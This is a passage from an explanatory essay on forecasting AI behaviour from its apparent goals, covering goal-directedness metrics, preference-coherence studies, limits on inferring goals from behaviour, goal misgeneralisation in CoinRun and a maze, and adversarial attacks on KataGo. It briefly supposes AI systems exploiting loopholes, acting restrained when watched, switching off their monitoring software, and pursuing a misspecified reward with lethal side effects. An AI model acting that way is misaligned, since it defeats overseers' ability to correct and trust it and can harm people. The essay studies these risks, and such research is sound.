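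This rule makes sense for a court guarding against manipulation, but a forecaster who followed it would sometimes ignore good evidence. DellaVigna and Gentzkow point out that uniform pricing affects merger analysis. If a chain buys the only competing shop in a town, profit maximisation predicts that prices there will rise. But if the chain charges the same prices everywhere, prices in that town may barely change. A strict version of Francis's rule would stop the chain from using this in its defence unless it could show that uniform pricing was profitable. A forecaster should still consider the chain's pricing history, because years of sales records are much harder to fake than a promise.

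An AI developer that says its model would never exploit a loophole is in much the same position as Dave. A forecaster should give more weight to how the model behaved when it had the chance to exploit one, and nobody had a reason to make it look restrained, than to the developer's claim.

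## Measuring how goal-directed an AI system is

A forecaster with records of a model's behaviour still has to judge how goal-directed the model is, meaning how well serving a goal explains that behaviour. Goal-directedness is easier to measure in AI systems than in firms, because researchers can run the same system hundreds of times on the same task and control its options.

### How much a goal helps to predict

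*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's intentional stance into a formula. The formula measures how much better an observer can predict a system's actions by assuming it pursues a certain goal than by assuming it acts at random.

Few systems choose the best action every time, so the formula uses a noisy maximiser, which chooses better actions more often than worse ones. For a single decision, its probability of taking action *a* in situation *s* is

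*π*<sub>β</sub>(*a* | *s*) = exp(*β* · *U*(*a*, *s*)) / Σ exp(*β* · *U*(*b*, *s*))

Here *U*(*a*, *s*) is the expected utility of action *a*, and the sum runs over every available action *b*. When *β* is zero, the maximiser chooses at random, and as *β* grows, it almost always chooses the best action. Of all the ways of choosing actions that achieve a given expected utility, this rule is the most random (it has the highest entropy). Using it therefore assumes nothing about the system except how well the system serves the goal.

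Maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, is then

MEG = max over *β* of the average of [log *π*<sub>β</sub>(*a* | *s*) − log(1/*n*)]

where *n* is the number of available actions and the average covers what the system really does. For a series of decisions, one adds up the terms, and *U* has to include the effects of each action on later steps.

Suppose a mouse smells cheese on its left or its right and can move either way. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1, and the mouse moves towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The noisy maximiser that predicts this mouse best has *β* = log 2, which makes it move towards the cheese with probability 2/(2 + ½) = 0.8. The average log probability this maximiser gives to the mouse's moves is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or −0.50. For random choice, the average is log ½, or −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse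 that always found the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for two actions, and one that found it 60 per cent of the time would score 0.02.

These numbers measure how strongly the mouse's behaviour favours the noisy-maximiser model over coin-tossing. If the mouse goes the right way on 16 trips out of 20, that record is about 47 times more probable under the noisy-maximiser model (the exponential of 20 × 0.19). A mouse that avoided the cheese 80 per cent of the time would also score 0.19, because *β* can be negative. A high score therefore shows that the goal helps to predict the system, but the system may be working against that goal.

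Agents get low MEG scores for goals that are easy to achieve. MacDermott and colleagues computed MEG for agents on a small grid with a cliff along one edge, and enlarged the target from one square to four. The agents still acted optimally, but their score for the enlarged goal fell because more ways of behaving now reached the target, so reaching it was weaker evidence that they were trying to. When the researchers instead searched for the goal that best predicted the agents' behavior, the score stayed high. The agents always went to the nearest target squares, so a narrower goal that valued only those squares predicted their behavior better than the enlarged goal did.

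This search would find a goal that perfectly fits Shah's twitching robot if the goal could refer to the robot's own movements. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that every agent that acts without randomness is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions. They avoid the problem by letting the observer restrict goals to outcomes, such as where the agent ends up. They warn that, for the same reason, measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would not be very informative.

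Nobody has yet shown that the method works for large systems. The calculation requires running alternative policies in the same environment, and may take too much computing power outside small grids. A score also applies only to the situations where it was measured. Two nearly identical agents can score very differently if a different first step leads one of them to spend the rest of its time somewhere else.

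### Whether a model uses the abilities it has

A mouse with a blocked nose might reach the cheese only 60 per cent of the time, even if it badly wanted the cheese. MEG would rate it as barely goal-directed, and would rate a healthy mouse with little interest in cheese the same way. A forecaster needs to tell the two mice apart, as with the football coaches who kicked too often.

Arike, Donoway and Hobbhahn (2024), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Language Models*, deliberately counted competence as part of goal-directedness, because an incompetent agent with a bad goal does less harm. On such a measure, more capable models tend to score higher even if they try no harder. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separated the two by comparing each model with what it could have achieved:

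goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

The scale resembles the one Hortaçsu and Puller used for electricity bidders in Texas, except that the top of this scale depends on the system's own abilities. If random choices would produce a 15 cm tower and a model's abilities would allow a 17 cm one, the model scores 0.75 for building a 16.5 cm tower. Even a weak model scores 1 if it builds the tallest tower its abilities allow.

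The tasks took place in a simulated world of three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 per cent of the block's height. A model that measures a 10 cm block and a 9 cm block once each will rank them wrongly about 23 per cent of the time. Averaging nine measurements of each block reduces this to about 1 per cent.

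Another task gave the heights and asked the model to divide the blocks into two towers as equal as possible. A third task also required the model to build the towers, while the environment randomly changed a fifth of the model's actions and sometimes inserted irrelevant passages from Wikipedia. The last task combined all of this with unknown heights. Everitt and colleagues measured each model's abilities by testing it separately on the parts of each task, such as estimating one block's height. They then simulated how well it would do on the whole task if it performed each part as well as it had in the separate tests.

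They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their shortfalls were small enough to be due to chance. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and then built a poor tower.

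A model's goal-directedness score often differed from how well it did the task. No model did the third task perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came close to doing it as well as their abilities allowed. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building the towers they were told to build, but did no better than the others when they also had to decide what to build, so they scored lower. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the test measured a fairly stable property of each model.

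Everitt and colleagues told Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" in some runs of the measuring task, and told it in others that its answer didn't matter. Encouragement improved its results and discouragement worsened them, particularly with five blocks. Even with encouragement, the model did far worse than its abilities allowed.

This could be because models perform worse in long conversations. Everitt and colleagues tested this by giving the Gemini models the parts of a task one at a time in a single conversation. The models usually did better this way than when they had to organise the task themselves, so length was not the main cause. But developers train models to keep answers short, and a model that stops measuring early may be doing so for that reason. The score covers only the goal in the instructions, so a low score doesn't show that a model lacks goals. The study also left out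 models trained to reason at length before answering, because they often made up the environment's replies.

### Preferences that fit a ranking

Everitt and colleagues gave each model a goal, whereas Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for goals that models might have without instructions. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed 23 models these descriptions in pairs and asked which event they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer.

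Models don't always give the same answer twice, so the researchers fitted a utility to each event that varies randomly around an average. The probability that a model chooses *x* over *y* is then

*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ((*μ*<sub>x</sub> − *μ*<sub>y</sub>) / √(*σ*<sub>x</sub>² + *σ*<sub>y</sub>²))

where *μ* is an event's average utility, *σ* is how much the utility varies, and Φ converts the result into a probability. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both *σ*s are 1, the model chooses *x* about 76 per cent of the time. The better this equation predicts choices that the researchers held back, the more the model behaves as if it had a single utility function.

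As models became more capable, the fit improved and circular preferences became rarer. A model choosing at random would have circular preferences in a quarter of all triples of events, but the largest models had them in fewer than 1 per cent. More capable models also valued gambles closer to the average utility of their outcomes, as expected utility theory requires. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60 per cent of the time.

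Critics pointed out that models often change their answer when the two options swap places. Mazeika and colleagues asked each question in both orders and combined the answers, so a model that always outputs "A" counts as indifferent. This is a reasonable way to treat a habit unrelated to the events, but it means some apparent indifference is just habit.

Another objection is that a model forced to answer may state a preference that doesn't affect anything else it does. Consistency alone can't refute this, since a model that always picked the option that came first alphabetically would have no circular preferences. The results on gambles are harder to explain away, because an alphabetical rule wouldn't lead a model to value a gamble at the probability-weighted average of its outcomes. But the models were still answering questions about imaginary events.

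In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) required 20 models to do whichever task they picked, so that their choices had consequences. In one experiment, the models chose between questions to answer, most of them taken from the website Quora. More capable models again had fewer circular preferences, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the frequency of cycles. Part of this correlation came from weaker models that strongly favoured whichever option was in a certain position, and excluding them weakened it to −0.60. In a second experiment, which used professional tasks from 44 occupations, the correlation after the same exclusion was only −0.25, which could easily be due to chance.

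The strongest model in the study was GPT-5.4. Developers have since released more capable models, and applying the trend to them requires extrapolation.

Wang and colleagues also found preferences that a forecaster might not expect in a helpful assistant. Given a choice between a longer and a shorter version of the same job, models picked the shorter one more often for tedious jobs, such as sorting words alphabetically, than for creative ones. This difference was larger in more capable models. The models broke no instruction by choosing less work, but a more consistent system may not pursue its user's intended goal any more strongly.

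### Preferences that don't motivate

If a model's ranking of events were a set of goals, the model should work harder for outcomes it ranks highly. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this on seven models. They first fitted rankings using Mazeika and colleagues' method, and these rankings predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and technical incident reports, and to translate Chinese texts. In each prompt, they promised that if the model's work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had ranked either high or low. Other language models, which were not told the prize, judged the work.

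Work done for a high-ranked prize won 51.2 per cent of comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could have done better, because when the prompt urged them to make an effort, their work beat the ordinary version 76.8 per cent of the time. The prizes did have some effect. When the models were offered funding for something harmful, their work got worse and won only 40.5 per cent of comparisons with work done for no stated prize.

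This is good evidence that a ranking from forced choices does not show what a model will strive for, but it is weaker evidence against goal-directedness in general, because a model that tries equally hard for every user, whatever a sponsor offers, is pursuing its assigned task much as its developer intended. Choices with consequences may also predict a model's behavior better than its answers about imaginary events. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) reports that preferences inferred from models' choices under uncertainty described their later actions substantially better than their stated preferences did.

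Rankings may also fit less well than they appear to. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested whether a single ranking with random noise could explain the choices of seven models whose weights are public. Under such a ranking, a model that chooses A over B 80 per cent of the time and B over C 80 per cent of the time should choose A over C at least 80 per cent of the time. This test is stricter than counting cycles, because a model that chose A over C only 70 per cent of the time would fail it despite having no circular preferences.

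The models failed this test on moral dilemmas, jokes, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes, even when the researchers kept the wording and order of the options fixed. When asked whom a runaway car should sacrifice, GPT-OSS 20B chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model contains several consistent rankings and switches between them from one answer to the next. Assuming several rankings often predicted choices better than assuming one. But their method found only one ranking in eight of the 28 combinations of model and topic, so something else must explain the failures there. Inconsistent answers also needn't come from conflicting values, since the models failed on city populations, where the correct answers form a single ranking.

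An agent working for someone else can also lack a single goal because its judgments of that person's preferences are inconsistent. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, had six models judge what a person would pay for flights, apartments and hotels. If such judgments are consistent, a person who would pay £200 for one flight and £150 for another should be willing to pay £50 to swap the second for the first. The models' judgments were so inconsistent that no single utility function could summarise them faithfully. An agent that relied on them could pursue different versions of its user's wishes depending on how it put the question to itself.

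### Consistent errors and random ones

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied how models fail. A system might fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal, or by doing something different and unhelpful each time. To separate these, they ran models at least 30 times on each question and split the average error in two:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the system's average result lies from the target, and variance is how widely its results scatter around that average. Suppose the target is 10. A system that always produces 14 has a mean squared error of 16, all of it from bias. A system that produces 6 half the time and 14 the other half has the same error, but its average is 10, so all of the error comes from variance. Hägele and colleagues define "error-incoherence" as the share of total error that comes from variance. It is 0 for the first system and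 1 for the second.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. A larger share of the models' error was random on questions where they reasoned for longer or took more actions. This was partly because such questions are harder, so the researchers also compared runs on the same question. Longer runs had a markedly higher random share than shorter ones, with about the same accuracy. On one open-ended question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 gave a different response in nearly every run.

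Model size had a less uniform effect. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. As the models grew, the random share of the remaining errors fell on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy.

Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. Larger networks made smaller errors of both kinds, but bias fell faster than variance, so the networks learned the correct target sooner than they learned to move towards it reliably. From these results, the researchers predict that when advanced AI systems fail at complex tasks, the failures will look more like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

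The prediction goes further than the evidence in several ways. One is that much of the variance on hard questions could come from models that consistently try to answer correctly but don't know how. A student who wants the highest possible mark but can't choose between two answers may guess, and guess differently on another day, even though the goal hasn't changed.

The tasks also had clear targets that matched what developers wanted. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge this, and divide bias into error from the system missing its training objective and error from the objective itself being wrong. They worry that the second kind will dominate where developers specify objectives badly, because greater capability can reduce the other errors but not that one. Cotra's model that learns to earn high ratings is one example of this problem, and the results provide little evidence about how such a model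 would fail.

Random errors can also shrink if a system can correct them. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to the same question, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers and bias didn't change. They point out that an agent often can't do this in the world, because it can't undo a deleted file or a sent payment and try again. But it can check a plan before acting on it, and many tasks allow later corrections. Allowing more reasoning slightly reduced the random share of errors in every model except Sonnet 4, perhaps because the models caught more of their own mistakes.

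### Why capable models can look both more and less coherent

Mazeika and colleagues found that models' preferences become more coherent as the models become more capable, while Hägele and colleagues found that models' errors sometimes become less coherent. Both can be right, partly because the two papers define coherence differently. A model with the same circular preferences in every run would be incoherent by Mazeika and colleagues' definition, even though its choices would not be random. A model could also rank outcomes with perfect consistency and still carry out a long task erratically.

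Because error-incoherence is a share of total error, it can also rise while behaviour becomes more predictable. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 40 and a variance of 10, and a large one has a squared bias of 2 and a variance of 3. The random share of error is 20 per cent for the small model and 60 per cent for the large one, yet the large model's results scatter much less and lie much closer to the target. A forecaster should therefore expect the large model to hit the target more often, but should also expect its remaining errors to be more random.

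Finally, Mazeika and colleagues asked for one-letter answers, while Hägele and colleagues found the most randomness in long tasks. Both found that larger models were more consistent on easy questions with short answers, where their studies are most alike. Length matters because small errors accumulate. If an agent takes the right action 99 per cent of the time and can't correct mistakes, it will complete a 300-step task without error about 5 per cent of the time. An agent that is right 99.9 per cent of the time will do so 74 per cent of the time. But if its users then give it 3,000-step tasks, its success rate will fall to about 5 per cent. It will seem to them as erratic as the first agent, although it serves its goal much more reliably at each step.

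A forecaster should therefore measure a system on tasks about as long and difficult as those in the forecast. The relative importance of random errors and bias also depends on how many runs the forecast covers. Over a million independent runs, random errors largely average out while the effects of a small bias add up, so the goal may predict the total effect well even when it predicts single runs badly. For a forecast about one irreversible action, such as shutting down a power grid, random errors matter as much as bias.

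### A score that depends on the question

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. It might want the cheese now, or want to keep another mouse from having it. An observer has to pick one of these descriptions before calculating a score, and the choice can change the score. They conclude that a score describes how well an observer's model fits the system, not a property of the system itself.

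They also argue that the calculation fails when agents respond to one another. If two mice compete for the same cheese, the best move for each depends on what it expects the other to do, which depends in turn on what the other expects of it. MacDermott and colleagues' model cannot represent this loop, and methods that can soon require too much computation as the number of possible decisions grows. This seriously limits the calculation's use for AI agents that bargain or compete, though a forecaster can sometimes avoid the problem by testing an agent against opponents whose behaviour is fixed.

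Another approach is to look for a system's goals in its internals. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a second program to tell from a network's internal parameters which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. They infer that networks can achieve the same goal in so many ways that the goal can't be recognised from the parameters. The experiment is too small to establish this for language models, and they acknowledge that the kind of program they used may have caused the failure. Mazeika and colleagues were able to predict a language model's preferences from its internal activity while it processed a description of an event, and their predictions were more accurate for larger models. But those preferences may not motivate any behaviour, so this is not yet a way to identify a model's goals.

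Rajcic and Søgaard are right that the observer chooses the question, and MacDermott and colleagues largely agree. They describe MEG as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides about a system's goals, and warn that a low score may mean only that the observer left out the outcome the system pursues. But observers who fix the same goal, available actions and situations will calculate the same score from the same behaviour. Similarly, whether Friedman's formula for falling bodies is accurate enough depends on what someone wants to know, but its error for a feather is the same for every observer.

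Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can be practical tools if researchers state their assumptions and apply them in suitable settings. They would rather place agents in realistic simulations and watch how the agents' behaviour develops. A forecaster can use both methods. In the quota experiment, for example, researchers could write down two goals in advance (finishing as many jobs as possible and following the supervisor's rules) and calculate how well each predicts the agent's choices when computing time is short. Another observer could test a third goal on the same 200 runs.

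## Identifying the goal and carrying it into new situations

Several goals can fit the same 200 runs equally well but imply different behaviour in the next one. A forecaster can therefore be right that a system pursues a goal but predict its behaviour wrongly because they have picked the wrong goal. Economists faced this problem when they studied firms that seemed to pursue something other than profit.

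### Firms that want sales

The managers who run a large company for its shareholders may care more about its size than its profit, since size often brings them higher pay and more prestige. In 1959 the economist William Baumol proposed that large companies maximise sales revenue, as long as profit stays high enough to keep shareholders content.

In the earlier pricing example, revenue is *P*(100 − *P*), which is largest at a price of 50 whatever each unit costs to make. With a unit cost of 20, a revenue-maximiser charges 50 and makes a profit of 1,500, only 6 per cent less than a profit-maximiser makes by charging 60. When the unit cost rises to 30, the profit-maximiser raises its price to 65, while the revenue-maximiser stays at 50. An economist who mistook the revenue-maximiser for a profit-maximiser would wrongly predict that it would raise its price.

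If demand grows to 120 − *P*, both firms raise their prices by 10, so watching the firm respond to demand would not expose the mistake. Someone who knew the unit cost could see that 50 was not the most profitable price, but economists often infer costs by assuming that firms maximise profit. Anyone who did so here would conclude that the revenue-maximiser's unit cost is zero, and its response to higher demand would seem to confirm this.

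Baumol's condition about shareholders makes the firm even harder to predict. Suppose they require a profit of at least 1,200. At a unit cost of 20, this limit has no effect, so the firm's behaviour doesn't reveal it. At a unit cost of 30, a price of 50 would yield a profit of only 1,000, so the managers have to raise the price to 60 to reach 1,200. The firm that otherwise responds least to costs therefore raises its price by twice as much as the profit-maximiser does.

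Economists use principal-agent models to study conflicts like the one between shareholders and managers. In these models, a principal delegates work to an agent whose interests differ and whom the principal can't fully monitor. *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* examines whether the models help to predict AI systems. They do suggest the direction of some effects. An agent can usually gain more at the principal's expense when its task is complex and hard to monitor, and less when it competes with other agents for the job.

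Small changes in the assumptions of a principal-agent model can reverse its conclusions, so a result about one kind of contract may not hold for another. Most of these models also assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent. Suppose someone rewards an AI for reducing carbon dioxide, knowing of only one way to do it, and the AI finds a chemical reaction that works but kills everyone. An economist could easily build a model in which this happens, but only by including the reaction from the start. The forecaster would still need to find out whether such an action exists.

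### Checking the engine

If several goals fit a system's past behaviour, looking at how the system produces that behaviour can help tell them apart. Friedman's critics recommended this for firms. In *Problems of Methodology*, the economist Herbert Simon (1963) separated three claims: businessmen want to maximise profit, they can and do work out how, and prices and quantities end up at the levels that maximise profit. Simon read Friedman as saying that it doesn't matter if the first two claims are false as long as the third is true. Simon replied that nobody had ever tested the third claim directly, and he could not imagine how anyone would. The Texas electricity study later did so for one market.

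Simon thought that economists should find out how businessmen actually decide and rebuild the theory on those findings. He did not demand perfectly realistic assumptions. He argued that a theory's conclusions will be approximately correct if real conditions come close enough to its assumptions, which is why physicists can use the theory of a perfect vacuum.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman gave the best-known version of this objection in *Why Look Under the Hood?* (1992). He accepted, for the sake of argument, Friedman's view that a good theory is one that predicts the phenomena it was designed to explain, but he denied that those predictions are therefore the only evidence worth having. A good used car is one that drives safely, cheaply and comfortably, but a sensible buyer still has a mechanic look at the engine, because a test drive shows only a little of how the car will perform. If buyers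 could observe all of the car's future performance, they would have no reason to open the bonnet.

Past accuracy supports a prediction only if whatever produced that accuracy will keep working, so a forecaster who applies a theory to new conditions has a reason to inspect its assumptions. Similarly, a mechanic's opinion is most useful when a car has broken down or its owner wants to use it in new conditions. Hausman accepted that some faults don't matter, such as a broken air-conditioner in Alaska, and that a long record makes inspection less important. If a friend's old Mustang has run for seven years without trouble, the state of its engine matters less to someone who will drive it in the same way.

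Friedman anticipated part of this when he wrote that a hypothesis that succeeds for one purpose deserves more confidence for another, depending on how closely related we judge the two to be. He also accepted that people sometimes have to judge a hypothesis before anyone can test it properly. But judging how closely two situations are related usually requires some idea of the mechanism. The cigarette tax and the wartime price ceiling both concerned cigarette prices, so an economist who ignored why manufacturers wanted to hold their market shares would have had little reason to treat them differently.

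Friedman could better reply that all theories simplify, so anyone who inspects a theory's assumptions will find some that are false and will need a record of successful and failed predictions to tell which of them matter. A mechanic knows that a worn timing belt is dangerous because such belts have snapped in other cars. Hausman partly agrees, since he would judge whether assumptions are close enough to the truth by how well the theory predicts a wide range of phenomena. Inspection therefore helps only as much as the inspector understands how the parts affect performance.

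That is a serious limit with neural networks. Levine (2026) writes in *Math for AI Safety* that even the engineers who design an AI system can often follow its reasoning only by reading its chain of thought, the text it produces while working through a problem. Newer models can increasingly reason without writing anything down. So a forecaster will often have to rely on a system's behaviour, and mathematicians have worked out some of what can't be learned from it.

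### Wanting cheese, hating cheese and wanting nothing

In a discouraging 2018 result, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann treated behaviour as the product of two hidden parts, a set of preferences and a planner that turns preferences into actions. An observer can learn something about the preferences if they know that the planner is perfect, but they can't separate the two parts without knowing how good the planner is.

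A mouse that always runs to the cheese may like cheese and plan perfectly. It may instead hate cheese and always choose the action it would like least. Or it may want nothing and have a reflex that moves it towards cheese. All three explanations predict the same action in every situation, so we can't tell which is right by watching the mouse for longer.

Scientists usually choose the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that this isn't enough to identify a person's goals from their behaviour, because some wrong explanations are nearly as simple as any that fit. For example, a program that describes a perfect planner with some preferences needs only a small change to describe a perfectly bad planner with the opposite preferences, who would behave the same way. The true explanation is likely to be more complicated than either, since it has to include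 the person's habits and biases.

A forecaster doesn't need to choose between the explanations while the mouse stays the same. The choice matters when the planner changes, as football coaches did when they began using better models. A mouse bred to be cleverer would find cheese more often if the original liked cheese and planned imperfectly, but would avoid cheese if the original hated it and planned badly.

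Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that an observer needs assumptions that observation alone can't supply. People make such assumptions about one another all the time. When someone says "I wish I hadn't done that", we assume they made a mistake, and we are usually right because we are built much like them. Forecasters can't rely on this resemblance with AI systems, but they often know a lot about what a developer rewarded, which makes some explanations of a system's behavior much more plausible than others.

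### Two models of one drug

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how well an observer can predict an agent whose goal is already known. They assume that the agent has a causal model of its world, meaning a set of rules for how each thing affects the others, and chooses the action with the highest expected utility according to that model. The observer knows the agent's utility and how often each result follows each action in the original environment, but can't see the agent's causal model. They also assume that the agent's beliefs about how often those results occur are correct, which they call grounding.

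Something in the environment then changes. The agent is weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one action as a mistake under every causal model that fits the record. It is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all actions but one in this way.

In the main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B, and tries to cure as many patients as it can. Blood pressure also affects the outcome, and the AI knows exactly how often each treatment works at each level of blood pressure. Its developers now want to use it on patients who take a second drug, which sets everyone's blood pressure to a particular level. Two-fifths of the original patients were at that level without the drug.

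The table divides patients into five equally common types, which the observer can't see, and shows who recovers. The AI could believe either model of the drug's effects.

| Patient type | Already at the drug's level | No drug: A | No drug: B | Drug, model 1: A | Drug, model 1: B | Drug, model 2: A | Drug, model 2: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
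| 3 | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Share recovering | 40% | 40% | 60% | 20% | 80% | 80% | 40% |

Both models fit everything the observer has recorded. They also make the same predictions for types 1 and 4, because the drug doesn't change those patients' blood pressure. They differ on the other three types, and nobody has seen how those patients respond at the new level. An AI will prescribe B if it believes model 1 and A if it believes model 2. The observer knows what the AI wants and that it is competent, but can't tell which treatment it will choose.

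Bellot and colleagues' first theorem identifies when an observer can do better. Suppose that utility *Y* lies between 0 and 1 and that the change fixes some variable at the value *z*. If the agent has no other information about the case, the observer can rule out action *d*\* exactly when some other action *d* satisfies

*E*<sub>d</sub>[*Y* | *z*] · *P*<sub>d</sub>(*z*) > *E*<sub>d\*</sub>[*Y* | *z*] · *P*<sub>d\*</sub>(*z*) + 1 − *P*<sub>d\*</sub>(*z*)

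Here *P*<sub>d</sub>(*z*) is how often the variable already had the value *z* when the agent took action *d*, and *E*<sub>d</sub>[*Y* | *z*] is the average utility in those cases. The left side is the least utility the agent could expect from *d*, given the known results and a utility of 0 in all other cases. The right side is the most it could expect from *d*\*, with a utility of 1 in all the unknown cases. The observer can rule out *d*\* only if the best case for *d*\* is worse than the worst case for *d*.

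An agent may also see some context *c* before it acts, such as the patient's age. The unknown cases might then all share that context, and the condition becomes

*E*<sub>d</sub>[*Y* | *c*, *z*] · *P*<sub>d</sub>(*c*, *z*) / (*P*<sub>d</sub>(*c*, *z*) + 1 − *P*<sub>d</sub>(*z*)) > (*E*<sub>d\*</sub>[*Y* | *c*, *z*] · *P*<sub>d\*</sub>(*c*, *z*) + 1 − *P*<sub>d\*</sub>(*z*)) / (*P*<sub>d\*</sub>(*c*, *z*) + 1 − *P*<sub>d\*</sub>(*z*))

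In the medical example, treatment B cures everyone already at the drug's level, who make up 40 per cent of patients, so its recovery rate is between 40 and 100 per cent. Treatment A cures half of that group, or 20 per cent of all patients, and might cure anywhere from none to all of the remaining 60 per cent, so its recovery rate is between 20 and 80 per cent. The observer can't rule out either treatment, because each one's best case is better than the other's worst case.

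If the treatments worked equally well at the drug's level but 80 per cent of the original patients had already been at that level, B's worst case would be 80 per cent and A's best case 60 per cent. The observer could then rule out A, leaving only B, so the AI would be strongly predictable. The same is true whenever more than two-thirds of the original patients are already at that level.

### What the bounds rule out

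A forecaster can use the theorem to rule out a harmful action if the agent has a safer option whose known results are better than the best the harmful action could offer. This works for new situations that resemble common old ones, but not for situations the agent has never met. If *P*(*z*) is zero for every action, every worst case is 0 and every best case is 1, so the forecaster can't rule out anything. Many worrying forecasts are about situations like this, such as an agent's first real chance to switch off the software that monitors it.

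Bellot and colleagues prove that if the agent learns that something has changed but not how, the observer still cannot rule out any action, however much data the observer has. Records from several different environments narrow the possibilities, as does information about the new environment or about which things affect which.

They also relax their assumptions. In the original example, the AI might expect B to cure up to 40 percentage points fewer patients than A. That figure rises to 55 points if the AI's beliefs about the original environment can be slightly wrong, with probabilities off by up to 0.1 in total. The AI might also care about its own idea of health instead of the test result that its developers measure. The figure is then 64 points if the two agree at least 90 per cent of the time when the test indicates health. It is 100 if the observer knows nothing about how the two are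 related, which means the AI's behaviour provides no information.

These are limits on certainty, and a forecaster often doesn't need to be certain. Under model 2, the drug makes treatment A cure everyone whose blood pressure it changes and makes treatment B cure none of them. A pharmacologist might think that very unlikely, and think a competent AI unlikely to believe it. The forecaster could then say the AI will probably prescribe B. That may be a good forecast, but it depends on the pharmacologist's knowledge of drugs as well as on the AI's record.

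Experiments offer another solution. Levine explains a theorem by Richens and Everitt about agents that keep choosing well when researchers change their environment in many ways and tell the agents what has changed. If the researchers know such an agent's utility, they can work out its causal model from its choices.

Suppose that a hidden condition decides which of two treatments can work, and that researchers gradually raise the share of patients for whom only B can work. If the agent switches from A to B when that share reaches a quarter, it must think that B succeeds three times as often among the patients it can help as A does among the rest. Repeating this for other parts of the environment reveals the rest of the agent's model. But the method requires an agent that is already competent in all the altered environments, and it doesn't reveal an unknown goal.

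### The coin and the ring of stones

Two experiments with game-playing systems show that a goal-based forecast can fail because it assumes the wrong goal or because the system lacks the skill to achieve it. In CoinRun, a simple video game, a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels that always had the coin at the right-hand end. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. It could still avoid obstacles, but it was using that skill for something its developers had not intended.

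*AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025) describes a similar experiment with a network that learned to find cheese in a maze. In training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. The network learned to go to that corner first and then look for cheese. It could have earned the same reward by learning to go to the cheese wherever it was, or to seek cheese near the corner and avoid it everywhere else. Presumably something about the network made the corner easier to learn, but Kokotajlo calls predicting such things more an art than a science.

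Mathematicians can't yet predict which rule an agent will learn, even in a much simpler game. Levine reduces CoinRun to a single line on which an agent can move left or right. "Move right" and "go to the coin" produce the same behaviour whenever the coin is at the right-hand end. For the simplest policies, which add up their inputs with fixed weights, mathematicians can prove that the way the game presents the coin's position determines which rule the agent learns. In September 2026 Levine listed the question as open for ordinary small networks, even those with only two hidden units.

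The other experiment involved KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any human. In 2022 a team including Tony Wang and Adam Gleave began training programs to beat it, and one of these programs won more than 97 per cent of its games. It got KataGo to build a ring of stones and then surrounded the ring, and KataGo didn't defend the ring until it was too late. Human players learned the trick and used it too. Researchers later tried to remove the weakness with further training and a different kind of network, but newly trained opponents could still win.

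KataGo was clearly playing to win, but the forecast that it would win failed because its skill didn't extend to unusual positions. If it could detect the danger to its ring of stones, it would save them. A more skilful CoinRun agent would still go to the wrong place, only faster.

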